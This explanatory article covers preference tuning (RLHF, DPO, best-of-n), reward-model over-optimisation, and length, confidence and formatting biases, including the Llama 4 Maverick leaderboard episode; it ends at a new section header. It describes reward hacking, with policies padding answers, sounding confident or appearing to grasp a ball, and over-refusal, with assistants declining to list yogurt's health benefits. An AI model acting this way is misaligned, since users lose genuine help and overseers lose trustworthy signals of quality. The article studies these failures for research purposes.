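# Partial and gameable alignment: why preference-tuned assistants still fail

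## How preference tuning works and where it can go wrong

Preference tuning is a stage in training AI assistants. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then collect people's judgements of which answers are better and train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tuned models are much more useful than untuned ones, but they still have failures that tuning did not fix, including some that it caused.

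Preference tuning can raise the scores a model's answers receive without making the answers better. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a study of how to train for several goals at once, some models refuse to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" when training puts most of its weight on harmlessness and little on helpfulness. The reward model used in training, a second model that gives each answer a number, scored such refusals highly. Another reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, gave the same refusals low scores.

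### From text predictor to assistant

A base model learns by predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, over a very large body of text. That objective doesn't take into account what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example. When asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, responded with three more requests for stories, also in French. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since a page of writing exercises might well look like that, but it is useless as an answer.

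The first fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model trains to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and the later judging, and the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. But Liu and colleagues point out that good written answers are expensive, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. Most people also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

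Learning from such choices is older than chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two independent papers from 2011 and attributes its appeal to the problems with hand-written rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. If the designer's formula leaves something out, the system may raise the number without doing the task. In one case cited in the survey, agents left a game early to avoid negative rewards. A reward learned from people's judgements should match what people want more closely. Kaufmann and colleagues think it often does, but note that researchers dispute how far this solves the problem.

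For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on a set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

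$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two answers have the same reward, the predicted preference for either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the predicted preference for it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would change none of these predictions, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

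The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write $\hat r$ for that number, $y_w$ for the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ for the one the judge rejected. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A pair in which the preferred answer scores one point higher adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging, while a pair in which it scores one point lower adds 1.31. The loss is an average over the comparisons that the developers happened to collect, and many later problems result from this.

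Judges also disagree. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of the contractors' choices. The models predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the choices of contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. Under the standard formula, everyone shares a single hidden reward. Liu and colleagues warn that this assumption can bias the scores where people really differ.

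### Optimising against the learned reward

In the last step the assistant itself trains against the reward model. At this point the literature calls the assistant a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. The policy $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

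The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The distance is the KL divergence, measured in nats, which is the average, over the trained policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. A larger optimisation strength $s$ weakens the penalty relative to the score, so the policy can move further from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

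This problem has an exact solution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use it in the following form:

$$\pi_s(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,s\,\hat r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp($s$ × reward), then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. For a real assistant, that total covers every text the model could write, so calculating it would take far too much computation. Developers therefore approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update.

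To see what the formula does, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. One is plain, one is good, and one is bad but has a feature that the reward model overrates.

| Answer | Learned reward | True reward | Reference probability | Probability at s = 1 | Probability at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 90% | 51% | 3% |
| Good | 2 | 2 | 9.9% | 41% | 19% |
| Overrated | 5 | −2 | 0.1% | 8% | 78% |
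| Average learned reward | | | 0.20 | 1.24 | 4.27 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.20 | 0.66 | −1.17 |

At $s=1$, most of the shift is from the plain answer to the good one, and true reward more than triples. The overrated answer becomes about 80 times as common, but it was so rare to begin with that this does little damage. At $s=2$, its multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and it becomes the dominant answer. The policy is then 5.2 nats from the reference, compared with 0.7 at $s=1$. Someone who looked only at the learned reward would think the $s=2$ policy was much better.

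Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of pressure without further training of the assistant. The model draws $n$ answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, take the distance between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy to be $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. In the invented example, the overrated answer wins whenever it is drawn, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000.

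Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. DPO aims at the same penalised objective, and the policy's probabilities, measured against those of the reference policy, serve as an implicit reward.

### What InstructGPT gained

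The results that made this recipe famous are from 2022. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement-learning stage for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

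Tuning lowered performance on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, as one might expect of a model that follows instructions better.

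The win rates also need careful interpretation. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely fitted the quirks of a few people. But both the win rates and the training data come from human choices between answers. If judges tend to share a mistake, the model can learn it and win more often as a result.

### Where the failures enter

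Nobody can write down the true reward, meaning what developers want from an assistant, so preference tuning uses judges' choices as a proxy. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices and then train the policy against the reward model. People then use the policy in ways the developers only partly foresaw. Part of what the developers wanted can be lost at each of these steps.

The learned reward can be wrong because the human judgements behind it were flawed. InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to other people's prompts without seeing where the answers would be used. OpenAI also told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the training labels did not fully reflect the company's stated priorities. The contractors were also told to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit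 uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is part of the reason InstructGPT tends to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. This was still better than GPT-3's claim that pumpkins are strong magnets. Judges can also mistake the appearance of success for success. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

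A reward model may learn the wrong pattern even from sound judgements. The yogurt refusals seem to be an example. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that the problem disappears on a second set of prompts, BeaverTails, where the requests are harmful and refusing is correct. That would fit a reward model that scores refusals highly whatever the question, though the study does not examine the reward model to check.

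Over-optimisation is a different fault, although it depends on an error in the reward model. In the table above, the reward model is identical at $s=1$ and $s=2$, including its flaw, but tuning helps at the lower strength and does harm at the higher one. Gao and colleagues produced this pattern of improvement followed by harm under controlled conditions, with a large fixed reward model in place of human judges.

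Preference tuning can also go wrong through distribution shift, a difference between the prompts and answers seen in training and those met later. Part of this shift arises during training. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from answers written by the supervised models, and reinforcement learning then moved the policy towards answers that those models would seldom have written. The rest arises in use. More than 96% of OpenAI's training data was in English, and each round of reinforcement learning was a single prompt with a single reply. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model said there was no clear answer, then said that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had hardly any practice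 at rejecting one. They did not test this explanation or the one they gave for the pumpkin answer.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Even a very accurate reward model can produce a policy that usually gives an overrated answer. In the three-answer example, if the developers draw pairs of answers from the reference policy and ask judges to compare them, the overrated answer appears in about one pair in 500. So a reward model that ranked all of those pairs wrongly and every other pair correctly would be 99.8% accurate. At $s=2$, the trained policy would still give the overrated answer 78% of the time.

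The algebra behind this is short. Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r=r+e$. The multiplier in the solution then splits into two factors:

$$e^{\,s\hat r}=e^{\,s r}\cdot e^{\,s e}$$

Preference tuning favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Overrated and underrated answers may balance out in the collected comparisons, but in the trained policy overrated answers become common and underrated ones rare. The same happens with best-of-n sampling, where the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be overrated as well as good.

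*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), summarizing earlier work, warns that a reward model with high accuracy on familiar comparisons may not produce a well-behaved policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), higher reward-model scores did not lead to visibly better policies. Eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 in later tests. The lowest-scoring reward model produced the highest-scoring policy, although the differences between policies were so small that their order could easily be noise.

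*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that give written reasons for their verdicts. Verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, all the accuracies fell between 73% and 76%, a range narrow enough to weaken almost any correlation. But on that same benchmark, a score that also took the written reasons into account correlated with policy quality at 0.95. The reward models therefore differed in a way that mattered for training but that verdict accuracy did not capture.

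More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. About all the others the data say nothing, so picking one of those is on average no better than following the reference policy. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and from this they derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

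$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer were relevant ($p=1$), collecting 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would raise the limit set by the data by a little over a third, from about 3.8σ to about 5.2σ. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit, though the learned reward can keep climbing. The theorem does not imply that true reward must then fall, but there is no further gain to justify the risk.

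This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They use a scheme by Manheim and Garrabrant to separate its forms, which have different consequences. In regressional Goodhart, the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, so high scores are partly luck. If both follow bell curves with equal variances, half of any gain in score is real, and true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute actual declines in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to answers unlike any in the comparisons, where an old regularity no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep raising its score for length well past the point where length helps. In causal Goodhart, length and quality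 went together only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding adds length without improving quality. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do.

### Other training signals in 2026

InstructGPT is a convenient example because its training was simple. It learned from written examples, then from one reward model trained on comparisons by a few dozen people. Assistants in 2026 usually learn from more than that, and Liu and colleagues describe two additions. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model does the comparing, often by following written criteria. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the reward, for instance by testing whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct.

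The reweighting formula does not depend on where the reward came from, so an AI judge with a blind spot or a test with a loophole can lead to over-optimisation just as a flawed model of human preferences can. If a current assistant hedges too much, the cause may be what human judges preferred, the criteria given to an AI judge, or the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The finished assistant looks the same in each case, so identifying the cause requires access to the training signals. *Which Preferences to Train On?* could trace the yogurt refusals to a particular reward model because it had that model's scores and a second reward model to compare it with.

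## Longer answers mistaken for better ones

A good answer to a hard question is often longer than a poor one because it explains more. It may also contain a list, and it usually sounds confident. Preference data record which answer a judge preferred, but don't rate accuracy, completeness or length separately. Any feature that preferred answers tend to share can therefore help a reward model predict the judge's choices, whether or not the judge cared about that feature. Length is especially easy to learn because it requires no understanding of the subject.

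Training then pushes the assistant toward longer answers. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for every extra 100 tokens, all else being equal. By the reweighting formula in the previous section, at $s=4$ each extra 100 tokens multiplies an answer's probability by $e^2$, or about 7, whether those tokens explain something or repeat it.

### Length as the main source of reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in learned reward came from length. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. From Stack they used 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with users' upvotes determining which answer counted as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies written by a language model that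 was prompted to make one reply in each pair worse.

They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin, to separate the effect of length from everything else. They also ran PPO without a reward model, using a reward that was highest at a fixed target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell as answers got longer or shorter than that. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models then compared the resulting answers with those of the supervised model that PPO had started from.

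| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% estimate is rough because WebGPT answers before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's supervised answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

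More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward that measured only length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The simulated judges may themselves like long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, but the learned reward contributed little to it beyond a preference for length.

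The reward models were much more biased towards length than the data they were trained on. The longer answer won only 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, yet the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models kept scoring the two answers in most pairs about equally. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, as did nearly all of those that were wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but PPO also responds to how much higher it scores, and the large differences came mainly from length.

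### Which errors more data can reduce

Some of the error in a reward model is random disagreement between judges, who misread answers, get tired, or face close calls. Such disagreement was common among InstructGPT's contractors. More comparisons reduce this kind of error. If each judge has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two answers, a majority of 25 independent judges will pick the worse answer about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 2% of the time.

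Now suppose that each judge has a 60% chance of preferring a padded answer to a shorter and better one. By the same arithmetic, adding judges makes the wrong verdict nearly certain. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that these judges were too lenient towards factual errors. Adding judges also wouldn't remove a shared preference for answers that agree with the user. To reduce systematic bias, developers have to change how people judge, for example by giving them time and tools to check facts.

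Even if the judges are right about every pair, the reward model can misgeneralise. If the more thorough answer is also the longer one throughout the data, a reward for thoroughness and a reward for length fit the comparisons equally well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size. More data help only if they include pairs that the two rewards would rank differently, such as a short, thorough answer and a long, superficial one.

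Singhal and colleagues tried something close to this by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. But on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing lengths is not enough if little else in the data is easy to learn.

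Disagreement can also come from groups that want different things. Suppose 60% of judges want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, and each judge chooses accordingly nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferences imply these differences in reward:

| Judges | Share | Choose the brief answer | Reward of brief minus detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want brevity | 60% | 90% | +2.2 |
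| Want detail | 40% | 10% | −2.2 |
| All together | 100% | 58% | +0.32 |

The reward model, fitted to everyone's choices at once, scores brief answers slightly higher, which matches neither group's preferences. A population of nearly indifferent people would produce the same 58%. If the two answers start out equally probable, training at $s=10$ makes the assistant give the brief answer 96% of the time, including to the 40% of users who strongly prefer the longer one. More comparisons would only measure the 58% more precisely. To do better, developers need to know which judge made which choice, or at least what kind of user is asking.

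### Current reward models

The 2023 experiments used small models and reward models that were often inaccurate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current benchmarks. For school maths problems, they prepared a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A reward model unaffected by length would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. None of the five did. An older model from 2023 performed at chance when the correct answer was concise but usually preferred it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers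 had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

A confident tone also raised the scores. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. InstructGPT, whose judges were told to reward admissions of uncertainty, had the opposite problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", to the features that reward models can favour.

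Larger reward models may reduce this problem somewhat. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. But developers still add explicit corrections for length. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), a recipe for tuning an open model, trains against one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested and reduces the reward of overlong answers whenever that reward is positive. Length bias can differ between kinds of prompt, so a developer may need such a penalty for chat even if newer reward models undervalue long answers to maths problems.

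Fein and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by editing the reward model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for padded correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then subtracted the part of each activation that lay along this direction. This reduced the bias without significantly lowering benchmark accuracy, and the same method also reduced biases involving hedging and the position of an answer in a list. It was much less effective against sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models, because a single direction doesn't capture either of them well.

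Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed amount of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that length and confidence both raised the learned reward, so when length was penalized, training pushed harder on confidence. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning steps and caveats, which might account for part of the drop in accuracy.

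Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, where the bias they targeted is almost certain to look smaller. The replacement bias may appear only after a policy has trained against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend training against that reward from at least two different starting models, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

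### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. For most prompts in *RewardBench 2*, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the paper's results, 84.1. It scored 98.4 at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3 at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Lamparth and colleagues used the same model in the experiment with the length penalty, where its top score did not prevent bias substitution.

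The usefulness of these scores depends on how the developer uses the reward model. They are a good guide for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers from the same assistant, and benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the chosen answers. For PPO, as the previous section described, the paper found little difference between policies trained against any of the decent reward models. It also found that results dropped when the reward model and the assistant were built from different base models, even if the reward model scored highly. Distance from the reference policy may also matter, because best-of-16 only selects among answers the assistant already gives, while PPO can move the assistant towards answers unlike any in the benchmark.

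Other studies report weaker or even negative relationships. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for particular users, found rank correlations between its own rankings and later performance of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks adapted for the same purpose did worse, at 0.14 or below. These figures are very rough. All are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked.

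*R-Align* compares two reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts and scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter assistant against each. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one assistant kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse had more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other model. In one example, a reward model correctly picks a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bulleted list as its reason. An assistant trained on such verdicts can learn to write lists and leave out the sympathy.

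### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Human votes also rank finished assistants. On LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a public website, a user enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, much as developers do when they train a reward model, and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a reason to build models that win votes.

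Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena objected to Meta's reading of its policy and said the company should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder reports that the model's answers in those comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on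 Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. The same article notes that LMArena had not expressly forbidden customised models and that the listed name included "Experimental". But Meta had not made clear that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away.

The released model did respectably on other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable.

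Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. Testing many variants and publishing the best score is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, by luck. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but LMArena's statement confirms the central fact about Maverick.

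### Correcting rankings for style

LMArena already had a partial correction. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the formula that predicts each vote. In its simplest form, with length as the only style feature, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\,\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}\right)$$

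Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, which the regression estimates from all the votes. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-token gap count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The full version also counts headers, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, the small model GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

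*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a similar regression to estimate which answer an automatic judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and LMArena's from 0.94 to 0.98. LMArena's voters also favour long answers, so the closer match is evidence that the judge agrees with voters, not that it measures quality alone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

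Style control lowered the experimental Maverick's rank only modestly, from second place to fifth. Arena's later extension, *Sentiment Control*, which also accounts for emoji and emotional tone, lowered its rank too. Voters preferred answers classed as very positive over neutral ones 64% of the time.

Fifth is still far above 32nd. The experimental version may have been better at conversation in ways that deserved votes, or it may have had an appeal that counts of words, headers and emoji don't capture. The regression cannot tell which, because it only analyses votes on answers as the models happened to write them. It can also correct too much. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that is longer because it reasons step by step, which may also be why it is right. Controlling for length would then remove credit the model had earned. They propose randomised trials to measure the effects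 of length and formatting directly.

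## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judges

To measure over-optimisation, researchers must track both the proxy reward and the true reward during training. The reward model supplies the proxy reward, but the only way to estimate the true reward is to keep asking people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. As they optimised harder against their reward model, people at first liked the summaries more, but eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

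Fitting a precise curve takes far more judgements than that, because the differences are small and every point on the curve needs its own comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a large, fixed "gold" reward model and defined its score as the true reward, so they could measure it as often as they liked.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained none of the random disagreement found among people. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the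 gold score during optimisation. They left the KL penalty out of most PPO runs because they found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked an answer about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

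### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Write $R$ for the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both curves, $\alpha$ sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly losses offset that gain.

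For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$. True reward peaks where the slope is zero, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The whole gain has gone by $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. Take the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$:

| KL divergence, in nats | d | Draws needed | Gain in true reward |
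|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The peak is at 6.25 nats, but the curve is so flat there that 147 draws do as well as 22,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws per prompt. With these coefficients, best-of-n therefore wastes a lot of computing long before it does serious harm.

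For reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain disappears at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, true reward peaks at 7.4 nats and the gain is gone at about 55 nats. KL divergences this large are much easier to reach with PPO than with best-of-n, because each PPO update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence under PPO grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

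PPO reached a given gold reward, and began to over-optimise, at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods were much more similar, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted scores outside the data used to choose it, since a curve with two adjustable coefficients can fit many data sets. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement-learning formula as strictly. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it cannot be right for the very start of training, but the alternatives they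 tried extrapolated worse.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly in proportion to $d$ and kept rising after the gold reward had peaked.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in $n$ draws, which is a safe assumption for a page of prose but less so for a two-word answer. The error changes the scale of the horizontal axis, but the gold reward still rises and then falls as the number of draws grows.

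### Reward-model size, data and policy size

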